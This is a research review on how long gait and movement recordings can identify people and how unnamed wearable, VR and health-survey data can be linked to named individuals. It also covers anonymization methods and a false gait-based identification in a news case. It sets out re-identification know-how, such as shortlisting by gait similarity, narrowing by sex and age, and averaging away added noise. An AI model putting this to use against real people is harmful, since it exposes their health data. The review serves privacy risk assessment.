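Friedman and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 298 people, retested them after about 19 minutes, and had usable recordings of 68 of them after about 11 months. In their largest set of features, the median ICC fell from 0.55 at the short interval to 0.41 at the long one, and the best rank-1 accuracy fell from 89.9% to 70.6%. The true decline in accuracy was probably larger. Each test used half of the people, so the gallery held 149 people in the short-term test and only 34 in the long-term one, and a smaller gallery makes identification much easier. Gait may be more or less stable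 than eye movements.

### Why persistent features identify people better

Friedman, Stern and colleagues (2020), in *Why Temporal Persistence of Biometric Features Is So Valuable for Classification Performance*, created artificial features with chosen intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) and compared the similarity scores. As the ICC rose, scores for two recordings of the same person became higher and varied less, while scores for recordings of different people stayed the same. This makes sense because random changes in a feature between sessions make a person's recordings less like each other, but no more or less like someone else's.

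If software uses cosine similarity to compare 20 independent, normally distributed gait features, the average score for two recordings of the same person is roughly equal to the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

| ICC of each feature | Average score, same person | Average score, different people | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | about 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | about 12% |
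| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | about 1% |

With 80 features instead of 20, an ICC of 0.5 is enough to bring the equal error rate down to about 1%. Software can therefore make up for unstable features by using more of them, and a signature made of many mediocre features may identify someone for longer than the stability of any one feature would suggest.

Correlations between features limit this effect in real data. Friedman and colleagues (2020) found that, in a dataset of eye movements and one of gait, the more persistent features were also more strongly correlated with one another. This spread out the scores for different people, which makes false matches more likely. Removing the correlations produced results that closely resembled those from the artificial data.

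### Changes within a single day

A person's walk changes measurably within hours. Horst, Eekhoff and colleagues (2017), in *Intra-individual gait patterns across different time-scales*, recorded nine healthy adults in six sessions on one day, with breaks of 10 to 90 minutes. In each session they walked barefoot 15 times along a 10-metre path. Floor plates measured the force of each foot, and cameras tracked leg markers to measure joint angles.

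The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each person to tell which of the six sessions a walk came from. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The classifiers were right 67.8% of the time from the forces and 86.3% from the joint angles. When they had to choose between only two sessions, longer gaps made the task easier:

| Time between the two sessions | Correct from forces | Correct from joint angles |
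|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80% on average | 88% on average |
| 130 to 150 minutes | 94–98% | 100% |

Horst and colleagues conclude that a person's gait keeps changing, even without injury or treatment, rather than only varying at random around a fixed average. They cite their own earlier study, which found changes from one day to the next.

Walking speed may explain part of the effect, because a slightly faster walk produces different forces. Average speed rose from 1.50 metres per second in the first session to 1.55 in the last. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test on nine people could easily miss a change that small. Small differences in marker placement on the skin could also have contributed to the joint-angle result, but they cannot explain the force result.

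A person's gait can change detectably between sessions and still identify them, because the change can be small compared with the differences between people. Suppose Anna's knee bends to 60.0° in the morning and 60.6° in the afternoon, and varies by only 0.2° within each session. A classifier trained on Anna's walks alone can separate morning from afternoon almost perfectly. If other people's knees bend to anywhere between 52° and 68°, the 0.6° change hardly affects anyone's ability to tell Anna from them.

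The experiment helps explain why single-session tests give such high scores. Participants walked barefoot, so shoes played no part, yet the same person's walks were already distinguishable when recorded ten minutes apart. Software trained and tested on walks from one session can identify someone by such temporary details, which may disappear within hours.

Horst and colleagues leave open whether a person's gait keeps drifting away from its original pattern or returns to earlier ones. If it keeps drifting, an old recording gradually becomes less useful for identifying the person. If it returns to earlier patterns, recordings from several times of day would already contain most of the variation needed to recognise the person years later.

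### A wrist sensor, a week to six months later

*Walking fingerprinting* (Koffman, Crainiceanu and Leroux, 2023) used other researchers' recordings of 153 people in two sessions, held between one week and six months apart. In each session, each person walked a 20-metre path six times with a motion sensor on the right wrist, which gave about 65 seconds of data.

The sensor took 100 readings a second. Koffman and colleagues combined its three axes into one overall acceleration so that the sensor's orientation mattered less. They then paired each reading with the one 0.15 seconds earlier, which gives 85 pairs for every second of walking. They placed each pair on a grid of 144 cells, with the earlier acceleration along one side and the later one along the other, and counted the pairs in each cell. In one second of one person's walk, 39 of the 85 pairs fell in a single cell. They repeated this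 with gaps of 0.30 and 0.45 seconds, for a total of 432 counts, which describe the rhythm and force of the walk without having to find individual steps.

They tried three ways of identifying people. Logistic regression estimated the probability of each identity from the counts. The machine-learning approach used whichever of several models worked best for each person. Functional regression used all the pairs without sorting them into cells. The table shows how many of the 153 people each method identified.

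| Method | Same session | Later session | Later session, among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional regression | 150 | 81 | 106 |
| Machine learning | 109 | 82 | 117 |
| Logistic regression | 140 | 63 | 114 |

Functional regression gave the best result within a session, 98%, but fell to 53% across sessions. Machine learning fell much less, from 71% to 54%, the best result across sessions, so the best method for a single session was not clearly the best for recognising people later.

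Even so, 54% is far above chance. Shuffling the names at random would match about one person correctly, however many people took part, while the software matched 82. An employer looking for one employee in a medical dataset of this size would have a better than even chance of picking the right record, if the employee was in it and the recordings were similar. The right person was among the top five candidates in 76% of cases, and someone who knows the employee's age and sex could often pick the right one from those five.

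Accuracy stopped rising once the recording from the later session reached about 50 seconds of walking. A longer recording averages out differences between steps, but it can't remove differences between days. Extra sensors may help more. Koffman and colleagues cite a method that identified 95.8% of people in the same dataset with five body sensors and 56.4% with the wrist sensor alone, although they don't specify whether that test compared different sessions.

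Some people's gaits seem to stay much more stable over time than others'. Koffman and colleagues plotted the grids of two people the software recognised and two it missed. The recognised people's grids looked similar in both sessions, while the other two people's did not. Four people are too few to show how common this is. But if it holds generally, the 54% average combines people an observer could recognise repeatedly with people who are fairly safe, and it can't be used to tell which group someone is in.

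The study also can't separate changes in gait from changes in clothing, shoes or sensor position. Participants chose their own clothes and shoes, though the organisers asked them not to wear slippers, and the sensor had to be reattached. Koffman and colleagues report one combined result for all the gaps between recordings, so it is unclear whether people were harder to recognise after six months than after a week.

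### Eight sensors from November to March

*MultiGait* allows a direct comparison of sensors, because all eight recorded the same walks. Todt and colleagues recorded the 199 people over two weeks in November 2024. In February and March 2025, 36 of them came back once and 28 came back twice. In every session, each person walked the length of the laboratory dozens of times, in the same five ways as in the BFId experiment. Each type of sensor recorded from four positions.

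The researchers tested 15 recognition programs. For the single-session test, they trained the programs on 80% of each person's walks from one session and tested them on the rest. For the test across sessions, they trained them on the recordings from November and March and tested them on those from February. The table shows the best result for each sensor across all programs and positions.

| Sensor | Within one session | Across sessions |
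|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 100% | 78.4% |
| Depth camera | 100% | 76.7% |
| Video camera | 100% | 73.2% |
| Thermal (long-wave infrared) camera | 100% | 71.7% |
| Near-infrared camera | 100% | 53.8% |
| Radar | 83.4% | 9.1% |
| WiFi, channel state information | 99.6% | 2.1% |
| WiFi, beamforming reports | 99.3% | 1.2% |

Random guessing among 199 people would be right about 0.5% of the time. Radar did somewhat better from its best position, but with these programs neither radar nor WiFi would be much use for finding someone months later. WiFi's near-perfect scores within a session, including BFId's, are therefore poor evidence that a router can recognise a returning visitor.

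Lidar and depth cameras, which manufacturers promote as private alternatives to video, worked at least as well as video for identifying people across the November and February sessions. From the low central position, the best program identified 76.7% of walks with the depth camera and 58.6% with the video camera. Todt and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs use only silhouettes and ignore the extra detail in video.

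Todt and colleagues suspect that software design explains much of the failure of radar and WiFi systems. Most of these systems use classifiers, whereas most camera systems learn to compare recordings with one another. If a classifier is trained on a person's walks from a single day, nothing in the training makes it separate the person's usual gait from what was particular to that day, so it may learn both.

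This explanation is plausible, but Todt and colleagues did not test it directly. The equipment is another possible cause. BFId rarely worked when the antenna was in a different place, and even a small change in the laboratory between November and February might have had a similar effect.

Six programs analysed the same silhouettes from the high central video camera. Across sessions, the worst, GaitSet, identified 8.2% of the walks and the best, GaitBase, 59.3%. People's walks had changed equally for both, so this difference must come from the software rather than from changes in gait. The best score for each sensor is therefore a minimum for how much identifying information remained after the winter, and a better program could score higher.

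Two limits of the study give reason to expect more accurate programs. Of the 199 people, 135 came only once, so the software saw few examples of how a person's recordings differ from month to month. The researchers also chose most of the programs' settings in the single-session test. When they tried new settings for five combinations of program and sensor, only radar improved, and its accuracy stayed below 10%, so better settings alone are unlikely to be enough.

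In some respects, the test was easier than real life. It took place in a laboratory, participants had been told to avoid loose clothing and heels, and all the sessions fell in the colder half of the year. For participants who also came in March, the software had a recording made shortly after the one it had to recognise. But the participants were mostly German and on average 23 years old, and a more varied group might be easier to tell apart.

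The scores also don't show that people's movements stayed the same, because silhouettes and lidar capture build as well as movement, and build changes little over a winter.

### Separating time from clothes, shoes and sensors

When someone returns after several months, their body may have changed, but so have their clothes and probably their shoes, and a worn sensor will sit in a slightly different place. To separate these effects, researchers have to vary one while keeping the others fixed. An invented experiment shows how:

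| | Same clothes and shoes | Different clothes and shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 98% | 65% |
| Six months later | 90% | 58% |

Changing clothes on the same day lowers accuracy by 33 percentage points here, whereas a six-month gap in the same clothes lowers it by only 8. Someone who compared only same-day recordings in the same clothes with recordings made six months later in different clothes would see accuracy fall from 98% to 58% and might blame time for the whole drop. Koffman and colleagues and Todt and colleagues both compared sessions that differed in both time and clothing.

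The older video dataset TUM-GAID also mixes the effect of time with that of clothing. It contains indoor recordings of 305 people, 32 of them filmed in both January and April. In January people wore heavy jackets and mostly winter boots, and in April they wore different clothes. Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic learning of gait signatures for people identification*, trained a neural network on how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame. The network identified 99.7% of normal walks among 155 people filmed in one session. In the test with months between recordings, which covered only 16 people, it identified 59.4%, or 62.5% with a different method of matching.

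These results are much weaker than the similar 54% for wrist sensors, because random guessing among 16 people is right about 6% of the time. They are also imprecise, because there were only two test walks per person, so 59.4% means 19 walks out of 32. Castro and colleagues also do not make it entirely clear which month the named recordings of the 16 people came from.

One of the older methods in the comparison averages all the silhouettes of a walk into a single picture. It identified 99.4% of normal walks within a session and 44.0% after three months and a change of clothes. Within a single session, its accuracy fell to 27.1% when people put on a backpack and to 52.6% when they put on only plastic shoe covers. The backpack and shoe-cover tests used a larger gallery, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the backpack reduced accuracy at least as much as three months and different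 clothes did.

Castro and colleagues' network was much more accurate with backpacks and shoe covers, at 97.1% for each. It had been trained on 150 other people who had also walked with backpacks and shoe covers, so it had learned to ignore both, but it had no comparable training for the change from winter to spring. Another older method, for which Castro and colleagues list only one result, identified 96.9% of the normal walks in the test across months. If that test was set up in the same way, most of the information needed to recognise these people was still present in April, and the other programs failed to use it.

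A simple experiment is missing for wearable sensors. Researchers could ask people to take off a watch and put it back on several times in an afternoon, then compare the loss of identification accuracy with the loss after several months. If the two losses were similar, people's gait would have changed little, and an observer could avoid much of the loss by training software on data from watches worn higher, lower or more loosely.

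### Training software to recognise what lasts

Wipperman, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Digital wearable insole-based identification of knee arthropathies and gait signatures*, tested whether software can learn which features of a person's gait persist over time. In a clinical trial, 40 people with knee arthritis walked for three minutes in insoles that measured pressure and movement, once on day 1, before treatment, and again on day 85, during treatment. A neural network turned each stride into 60 numbers, which the researchers used to measure how much strides differed.

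One person's strides were closer together when they came from the same day than from different days. The researchers then trained a second network on about half of the patients, using recordings from both days labelled only by person. Among the patients not used in training, each person's strides from day 1 and day 85 were closer together than with a network trained on day 1 alone. The second network had apparently learned something about which features last that also applied to people outside its training data.

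The effect was modest. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, without correcting for the number of comparisons, and strides from the same day were still closer together. Wipperman and colleagues measured distances between strides rather than how often the software found the right person. If the treatment relieved someone's knee pain, their walk really did change, and training the software should not be expected to remove that difference completely.

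The second network was tested on people it had not been trained on, which matters for privacy. An observer can train an encoder on other people who were recorded repeatedly, and then needs only one old recording of Anna to recognise her years later. Researchers need datasets such as *MultiGait* to measure this risk, but the same datasets can be used to train such an encoder.

### Beyond six months

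None of these gait tests covers a gap of more than six months. The repeat visits in Gabet and colleagues' study were probably about two years apart, but the study gives no match rate for them. A hospital deciding how long to protect a recording of someone's walk therefore has no measurement of how long the recording can identify that person.

Some physical changes would probably make an old recording useless for identifying someone. Vidal and Lacquaniti link a person's style of movement to their stage of development and note that illness and intensive training can alter it. A recording of a ten-year-old is unlikely to identify the adult, whose legs are much longer, and a stroke or a new hip could suddenly change how someone walks. A healthy adult goes through no such change, and their limb lengths stay almost the same for decades. Anyone releasing a recording of a healthy adult would therefore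 be unwise to rely on the recording's age to make it anonymous.

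## Linking unnamed movement records to named people

An employer that holds a named recording of someone's walk could use it to look for that person's record in a hospital's unnamed data. Whether this works depends on the gait comparison and on what else the employer knows.

### What an observer needs

To make such a link, an observer needs an unnamed record, a second recording of the same person with a name attached, and a way to compare the two. Extra facts, such as the person's sex or age, then narrow the candidates. If the dataset covers *N* people, the number of candidates left is

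*N* × *c* × *f*

where *c* is the share of people the comparison keeps and *f* is the share of those who fit the extra facts. Suppose a hospital shares recordings of 2,000 patients, and an employer has a named recording of Anna. If the comparison keeps the closest 1%, 20 patients remain. If one in ten of these is a woman in her forties, the employer has two candidates. Anna is one of them only if she took part in the study, the comparison kept her record and the employer has her age right.

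The unnamed records are often easy to get. For example, anyone can download the raw wrist-sensor readings that the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collected from about 16,000 people between 2011 and 2014.

When linking movement records to people, the named recording is usually the hardest thing to obtain. Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2022) reviewed 72 studies of identification from wearable sensors in *Does de-identification of data from wearable Biometric Monitoring Technologies*, and stressed that matching two records identifies someone only if one of the records has a name. Another review, *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, calls the results of such studies "pseudo-reidentification".

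Chikwetu and colleagues note that people have often dismissed the risk of re-identification because outsiders seldom have the names, but that companies increasingly share data with one another. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* warns that the manufacturer probably owns the data from a patient's device and is very likely to share or sell it. A company that sells smartwatches may already have the names that most outsiders lack, along with its customers' daily recordings.

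An observer also needs some reason to think the person is in the dataset. Only about one American in 20,000 wore a wrist sensor for NHANES in those years. If an employer searched the data for all 10,000 of its staff, probably at most one of them would be in it. Software that always returns the closest match would still return one for every employee, and nearly all of those matches would be false.

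### A week of wrist data from a national survey

In *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025) tested the comparison step on the NHANES recordings. Participants had worn the sensor for seven days of ordinary life, and nobody had noted when they were walking, so the researchers used a pattern-matching program to find stretches of walking at least ten seconds long. They used 135 seconds of each person's walking for training and 45 for testing, and converted each second into 432 counts, as in the earlier wrist study of 153 people.

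The researchers trained a separate model for each participant to distinguish that person's walking from everyone else's. To identify the person in a test recording, the software scores the recording with every model and ranks the participants by their models' scores.

The researchers divided the data in two ways. For 13,367 people, they picked the training and test seconds at random from the whole week, so both sets included data from the same days. For 10,770 people with enough walking on two days, they trained on one day and tested on a later one.

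With so many participants, each person's walking makes up less than 0.01% of the training data. A model can therefore be right almost every time by labeling everything "someone else". The researchers tried several corrections, such as giving the seconds of walking data from that person as much total weight as everyone else's combined. The table shows the results before and after these corrections.

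| Result | Days mixed (13,367 people) | Separate days (10,770 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right person ranked first, basic model | 9.7% | 0.03% |
| Right person in the top 1%, basic model | 68% | 26% |
| Right person ranked first, corrected model | 34% | 5.2% |
| Right person in the top 1%, corrected model | 96% | 32% |

Both corrected figures for mixed days come from the weighted model, while those for separate days come from two different corrections. Another correction ranked the right person first in 41% of mixed-day cases, but its published results must contain an error, because they show the right person in the top five more often than in the top 1%, which is a much longer list.

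The 96% figure in the study's summary applies only to the test that mixed days. That test was much easier because a training second and a test second could come from the same short walk, and few observers would have a named recording of the walk they were trying to identify. The typical participant had about 17 minutes of detected walking, in stretches of about 14 seconds. If the software picks 135 training seconds at random from those 17 minutes, about 84% of test seconds share a stretch with at least one of them.

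The results for separate days are a better guide. The correct person ranked first in 5.2% of cases, which is about 560 matches, where guessing would produce about one. The recordings clearly contain information about identity that lasts from day to day, but an observer who trusted the first name on the list would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

Even this test made identification easier in some ways, because the separate days fell within one week and participants wore the same sensor on the same wrist throughout. An observer would more often have a named recording from another device, made months or years before or after the unnamed one. Koffman and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell between days because of changes in mood, tiredness, daily routine and the sensor's position.

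Three minutes is also a small sample of walking from a device that people wear all week. With 30 minutes per person, the basic model ranked the right person first in 59% of cases in groups of 100 on separate days, compared with 28% in the main three-minute test. Among 1,541 people, it ranked the right person first 27% of the time and in the top five 45% of the time. These people may not be typical, since they had to walk enough to provide 30 minutes of data. But a company with months of recordings could probably do considerably better than 5.2%.

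The computing required is unlikely to stop anyone. Training each person's model against about 500 other people worked as well as training it against all 13,367. Koffman and colleagues estimate that, once the periods of walking have been identified in the recordings, an ordinary computer could finish the analysis using three minutes of walking per person in 21 hours.

### From 134 candidates to eight

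The top 1% of 13,367 people is about 134 people. An observer can shorten this list using sex and age, which many datasets include and which an employer, neighbour or insurer would know. If half the people on the list are women, knowing the person's sex leaves about 67. Then knowing their age band leaves about eight, if the band contains one person in eight, as a band of roughly ten years would in a survey of both children and old people.

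| Step | Days mixed | Separate days |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the test | 13,367 | 10,770 |
| Top 1% after comparing walks | 134 | 108 |
| Same sex | 67 | 54 |
| Same age band | about 8 | about 7 |
| Chance that the right person is among them | 96% | 32% |

The calculation assumes that the shortlist has the same mix of sexes and ages as the whole survey. It probably doesn't, because people of similar age and build tend to walk alike. If three quarters of the 134 on the shortlist were the right sex and a quarter of those were in the right age band, about 25 would remain instead of eight.

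After removing people of the wrong sex or age, an observer could also pick the remaining candidate the software ranked highest. Removing those people can't lower the right person's rank, so with mixed days this pick would be right at least 34% of the time. Height, weight and ethnicity, which NHANES also records, could narrow the list further.

The list of candidates grows with the size of the dataset. With mixed days, the basic model ranked the right person first in 78% of cases among 100 people, 37% among 1,000 and 9.7% among 13,367. The share of cases in which the right person ranked in the top 1% fell much less, from 78% among 100 people to 68% among 13,367. With separate days, that share was 28% among 100 people and 26% among 10,770. The comparison therefore rules out about the same proportion of people whatever the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset leaves more candidates for the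 extra facts to rule out.

### When extra facts do most of the work

*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used NHANES data from 2003 to 2006, when participants wore the sensor on the right hip. The researchers added up the intensity of each person's movement over 20-minute periods. These totals show when someone was active but not how they walked, so the study did not analyse gait.

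The researchers imagined a health-care network that shares patients' activity data and medical records without names. An employer that already has its workers' names, personal details and activity data from a wellness programme tries to match the two sets. To simulate this, they trained software on each person's activity from Monday to Wednesday, then tested whether it could identify the same person from their activity on Thursday and Friday. The data from both periods included age, sex, education, household income, ethnicity and country of birth.

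| Information used, adults in 2003–2004 | People identified |
|---|---|
| Activity alone | 6% |
| Activity, age and sex | 32% |
| All six personal details, no activity | about 81% |
| All six personal details and activity | 95% |
| All six personal details and daily activity totals | 87% |

The 95% figure therefore reflects the personal details more than movement. Many of the 4,720 adults had a combination of the six details that nobody else in the dataset shared. Activity data helped to separate the others, reducing the number of adults the software failed to identify from about 890 to 242. Activity data that identifies only 6% of people among thousands can still help to distinguish between two or three people with the same details.

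Adding even daily totals to the personal details raised accuracy by about six percentage points. Part of that accuracy may come from people's routines, such as when they get up or travel to work. Na and colleagues say that accuracy might have been lower if the data had not shown local time.

This imagined employer starts with a great deal of information. The personal details in both sets came from the same interview, so they always matched, whereas an employer's record of someone's household income could easily differ from what that person told a survey. The employer also knows that every worker is in the health data. Na and colleagues relaxed this assumption by leaving a fifth of the people out of each set, and the software still gave the right answer for 90.5% of the adults, including those it correctly reported as missing. They expect accuracy to fall substantially if the two sets have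 fewer people in common.

The only match in a sample may also not be the only match in the country. A 52-year-old woman with a particular income, education and birthplace may be unique among 4,720 adults but share those details with thousands of other Americans. If the employer doesn't know that she took part, the matching record could belong to any of them.

### Searching for someone who may not be there

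Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues (2021), in *WristPrint*, studied an observer who has a named person's wrist recording but does not know whether that person is in the unnamed data. In their example, an insurer or employer that collects movement data to reward healthy habits could search public research data for the same people and learn about their smoking, pain or drug use.

The researchers used data from 353 full-time employees who wore a wrist sensor for ten weeks. The database contained 226 of them, and the rest served as strangers. The software cuts a recording into 20-second pieces and estimates the probability that each piece belongs to each person in the database. It then averages each person's probabilities across the pieces and returns the person with the highest average, or "not present" if no average reaches a threshold.

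Saleheen and colleagues put the average re-identification risk from sharing a full day of data at 96%. They define the risk as

*T* × *ρ* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *ρ*)

where *T* is the share of people in the database whom the software matches correctly, *F* is the share of strangers it wrongly matches, and *ρ* is the share of all the people searched for who are in the database. The measure therefore counts correct answers of "not present" as well as correct matches. If only 1% of the people searched for were in the database, software that always answered "not present" would score 99% without identifying anyone.

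Given an hour of walking data, the software found 94% of the people who were in the database and wrongly matched 1.75% of those who weren't. If an insurer ran this search for 10,000 customers, 50 of whom took part in the research, it would find 47 of the 50 but also wrongly match about 174 other customers. Nearly four in five of the insurer's matches would attach someone else's medical history to a customer.

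A larger database would probably produce more false matches. A false-match rate of 1.75% across 226 records is about one in 13,000 per record. If that rate stayed the same and the comparisons were independent, about 64% of strangers would have at least one false match in a database the size of the NHANES test. Saleheen and colleagues calculate that their software's features for walking could distinguish about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> people. They extrapolated this from 353 people, and the false matches among only 226 records give little reason to rely on it.

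The figure for a full day reflects more than gait. Participants wore the sensor for about ten hours a day and spent about eight of those hours sitting or standing still, 30 minutes walking and six minutes exercising. Fifty minutes of walking gave a re-identification risk of 77%. Six minutes of exercise revealed about as much as 40 minutes of walking, and eight hours of keeping still revealed about as much as 30 minutes of walking.

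Some of the identifying information may have come from the sensors themselves. Each participant wore the same device throughout, and every accelerometer has small calibration errors. Saleheen and colleagues cite a study that recognised 53% of stationary devices from such errors. This could help explain why people were partly identifiable when they hardly moved, although the higher risk from exercise suggests that movement mattered too.

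### Identifying 55,541 players of a virtual-reality game

The largest of these tests comes from virtual reality (VR), where a headset and two hand controllers continuously record the position and orientation of the user's head and hands. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings of 55,541 people playing *Beat Saber*, a game in which players swing two virtual swords at blocks in time to music. After training on five minutes of movement per player, their software identified the right player 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73.20% of the time from ten seconds.

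Nair and colleagues trained and tested the software on different sessions, but they counted a new session whenever a player had stopped for more than ten minutes. Some test recordings may therefore have come from the same evening and room as the training recordings.

These results are far better than those for wrist sensors in NHANES, probably in large part because of the type of data. A headset shows roughly how tall someone is, and the controllers show how far they reach, while the wrist study used only the overall strength of acceleration. The players were also all doing the same task, often after hours of practice, and the software received the position and timing of the blocks they were trying to hit. Nair and colleagues argue that fixed traits such as height can be enough to identify people in groups of up to about 500, but that identifying people in a group of 55,541 also requires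 differences in how they move.

The result does not show that software could identify a player in another application. Nair and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which 22 people pointed, grabbed, walked and typed in VR, and software identified at most 40% of them across two sessions. They compare their accuracy with that of face and fingerprint recognition, but their test was closed-set, so it did not measure how often the software would falsely match a stranger.

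In this test, the observer had earlier recordings of every player, labelled by account, which is realistic for this game. *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (Ibragimov and Ragan, 2026) explains that players who want a place on the game's public leaderboards must upload a recording of their movements to prove their score. More than 100,000 people have done so on one leaderboard, and anyone can download the recordings. An observer could therefore use a player's movements to link a second account, opened under another name, to the first. The observer would still need to know who owns one of the accounts to learn the player's real name.

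Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of movement data from VR and similar headsets. They describe three ways to obtain this data without stealing it. The headset's maker receives it directly. App developers can capture it during use, and other players can do so by filming someone's avatar. Anyone can also collect it later from public datasets and leaderboards.

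Of the 62 papers that tested ways to extract private information, 49 were about recognising people. Only one paper in the review tested how accuracy changes with the number of candidates. This is a serious gap, because accuracy in the NHANES results depended heavily on that number.

### The objection that both recordings came from one source

Device makers and researchers who share data can argue that these demonstrations make the task unrealistically easy. In each case, the researchers split every person's data from a single dataset in two and used software to match the halves. An outsider would have to match data from different devices, collected for different purposes and perhaps years apart.

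| Study | Same device for both recordings? | Time between recordings | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koffman and colleagues | Yes | Less than a week | None |
| Na and colleagues | Yes | Less than a week | Six personal details from one interview |
| Saleheen and colleagues | Yes | Less than ten weeks | None |
| Nair and colleagues | Probably, for most players | More than ten minutes | Same game, with the position of each block |

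The objection is largely right about the accuracy figures. Most of the studies in Chikwetu and colleagues' review recorded people in a single session or over a short period. The 13 gait studies averaged 34 participants, and one study identified all 30 of its participants from ten seconds of wrist data. In all but four of the 57 studies that reported the share of people identified correctly, that share was between 86% and 100%. But the review included only studies that had demonstrated identification, so it cannot show how often attempts fail.

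Every study in the review also started with a complete list of participants. Chikwetu and colleagues distinguish between matching a recording to one of *N* known participants and naming the person recorded without being told who took part. None of the 72 studies attempted the second task.

The objection is less convincing as a reason to consider shared data safe. Many people wear the same popular model of watch for years, so a research recording and a named one could easily come from the same model, or even the same watch, and the manufacturer may hold both recordings. On a VR leaderboard, named and unnamed recordings can already come from one source. A stranger is unlikely to have matched data, but a company that already collects someone's movements may well have them.

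A more convincing test would start with people who had contributed to a shared dataset some years earlier. Researchers could record them again with their own watches, add people who had never taken part, and ask an independent team to find the matches. The results would show how many participants an outsider could find and how many strangers the software would wrongly match to a record in the dataset.

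### Cases outside research

People have been re-identified from other kinds of data. Chikwetu and colleagues describe how someone found the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous health insurance records of state employees. Na and colleagues cite similar work with online searches, film ratings and genetic data. They also mention that location data shared from fitness trackers revealed military sites in 2018, although this exposed places rather than named individuals.

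There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone using movement alone to name a person in a shared dataset from wearable sensors. However, gait analysis of video recently contributed to a false identification. On the evening before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, a masked person left pipe bombs outside the headquarters of both main political parties in Washington. Almost five years later, Blaze News' *Former Capitol Police officer a forensic match for Jan. 6 pipe bomber* (2025) falsely linked a woman to the bombs, partly because a computer program had rated her gait a 94% match for the bomber's.

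Less than a month later, the FBI announced that the bomber was a man, according to Law&Crime. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-Capitol Police officer sues Blaze* (2026) reports that the article led the FBI to investigate the former officer, who sued the publisher in April 2026. The publisher has since retracted the article.

The case had most of what a link requires: an unnamed recording, a named one and software to compare them. But the article didn't say how common such a match would be, and without that figure, a 94% match is weak evidence that both recordings show the same person. The bomber's sex, a reliable extra fact, was enough to rule the woman out. SAN's *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case* notes that the American Bar Association had cautioned against identifying a suspect by gait analysis alone.

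The official investigation also narrowed a large set of records. Michigan Public (2025) reports that investigators examined 233,000 purchases of a type of end cap used in the bombs but would not say which piece of forensic evidence led them to the man they named as the suspect.

The lack of a documented case involving wearable data is only weak evidence that nobody has made such a link. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to find out who downloaded public movement data. An insurer that matched its customers to a research dataset would have little reason to announce it, and a customer might notice only a higher price.

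## Removing identity from gait data

Before sharing a gait recording, a hospital could replace the patient's name with a code and also alter the recording so that software no longer recognises the patient. But the altered recording must still be useful, whether for counting steps, assessing a limp or detecting a factory worker's fall.

*Anonymization Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data* (Hanisch, Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 142 studies of ways to alter recordings of walks, voices, eye movements and other behaviour. Many tested their method only against software trained on unaltered recordings, which makes the protection look stronger than it is.

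### Blurring, coarsening and deleting

To blur a video, software finds the walker in each frame and replaces every pixel of the figure with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels. Some versions also average across neighbouring frames. A viewer can still see someone crossing the room, and the rhythm of the walk and the rough proportions of the body probably survive. Blurring can also make footage much less useful to software. *Privacy Beyond the Face* (2025), a study of anonymised factory footage, cites earlier work in which software could hardly detect pedestrians after full-body blurring.

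Coarsening reduces the detail in joint positions or sensor readings, for example by rounding them or keeping fewer per second. It preserves the general course of the movement, which is often enough to identify someone. In a virtual-reality study that Hanisch and colleagues (2025) describe, coarsening made single movements harder to identify but did not protect people over a whole session, probably because an observer could combine many movements.

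Deleting features can work better when identifying people and using the data for its intended purpose depend on different features. One study of accelerometer data found that features describing how the signal changed over time contributed more to identifying people, while features describing its frequencies contributed more to recognising their activities. Deleting the time-based features reduced activity recognition only from 96% to 87%, a loss a fitness app could tolerate, but identification still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 90%. Deleting data about particular body parts is less promising, because different parts carry overlapping information about identity.

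### Adding noise

Another approach adds random noise to joint positions or acceleration readings, but noise weak enough to keep the recording useful leaves people identifiable. The review describes two studies of movement data in which noise strong enough to hide identity also made the data useless.

An observer can filter out much of the random noise added to gait data, partly because bodies move smoothly and random errors do not. Suppose a hospital adds a separate random error, with a standard deviation of 10 mm, to every reading of a patient's knee position. If an observer averages readings from the same moment across 25 similar strides, the error's standard deviation falls to 10/√25, or 2 mm.

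A second person's walk can serve as more realistic noise. In one study, a neural network merged silhouettes of two walkers into a new walk. Recognition software identified the original walker between 1% and 20% of the time, depending on the camera angle. In a later version, which used an artificially generated second walk, the identification rate was between 10% and 30%.

### Altering the outline and timing

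Few methods change the timing of a walk. One that does converts silhouettes of the walker into a list of numbers, then replaces that list with a weighted average of the most similar lists from other people. This moves the walker's outline towards one that several people share. The method then speeds up some parts of the stride and slows down others, without changing their order, and draws new silhouettes.

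The anonymized data still show a person walking, but a clinician could no longer rely on them to measure how long each step took. Identification fell from about 100% to 29%, 21% or 4%, depending on the recognition program. Testing with only the third program would have made the method look far more effective than testing with only the first.

### Replacing the person but keeping the pose

A program can also erase the person from a video and generate an artificial one in the same pose. DeepPrivacy2, a widely used example, replaces the face, body and clothes. It is designed to preserve the movement, so a factory can still see that someone is lifting a box, but much of the gait signature may also survive.

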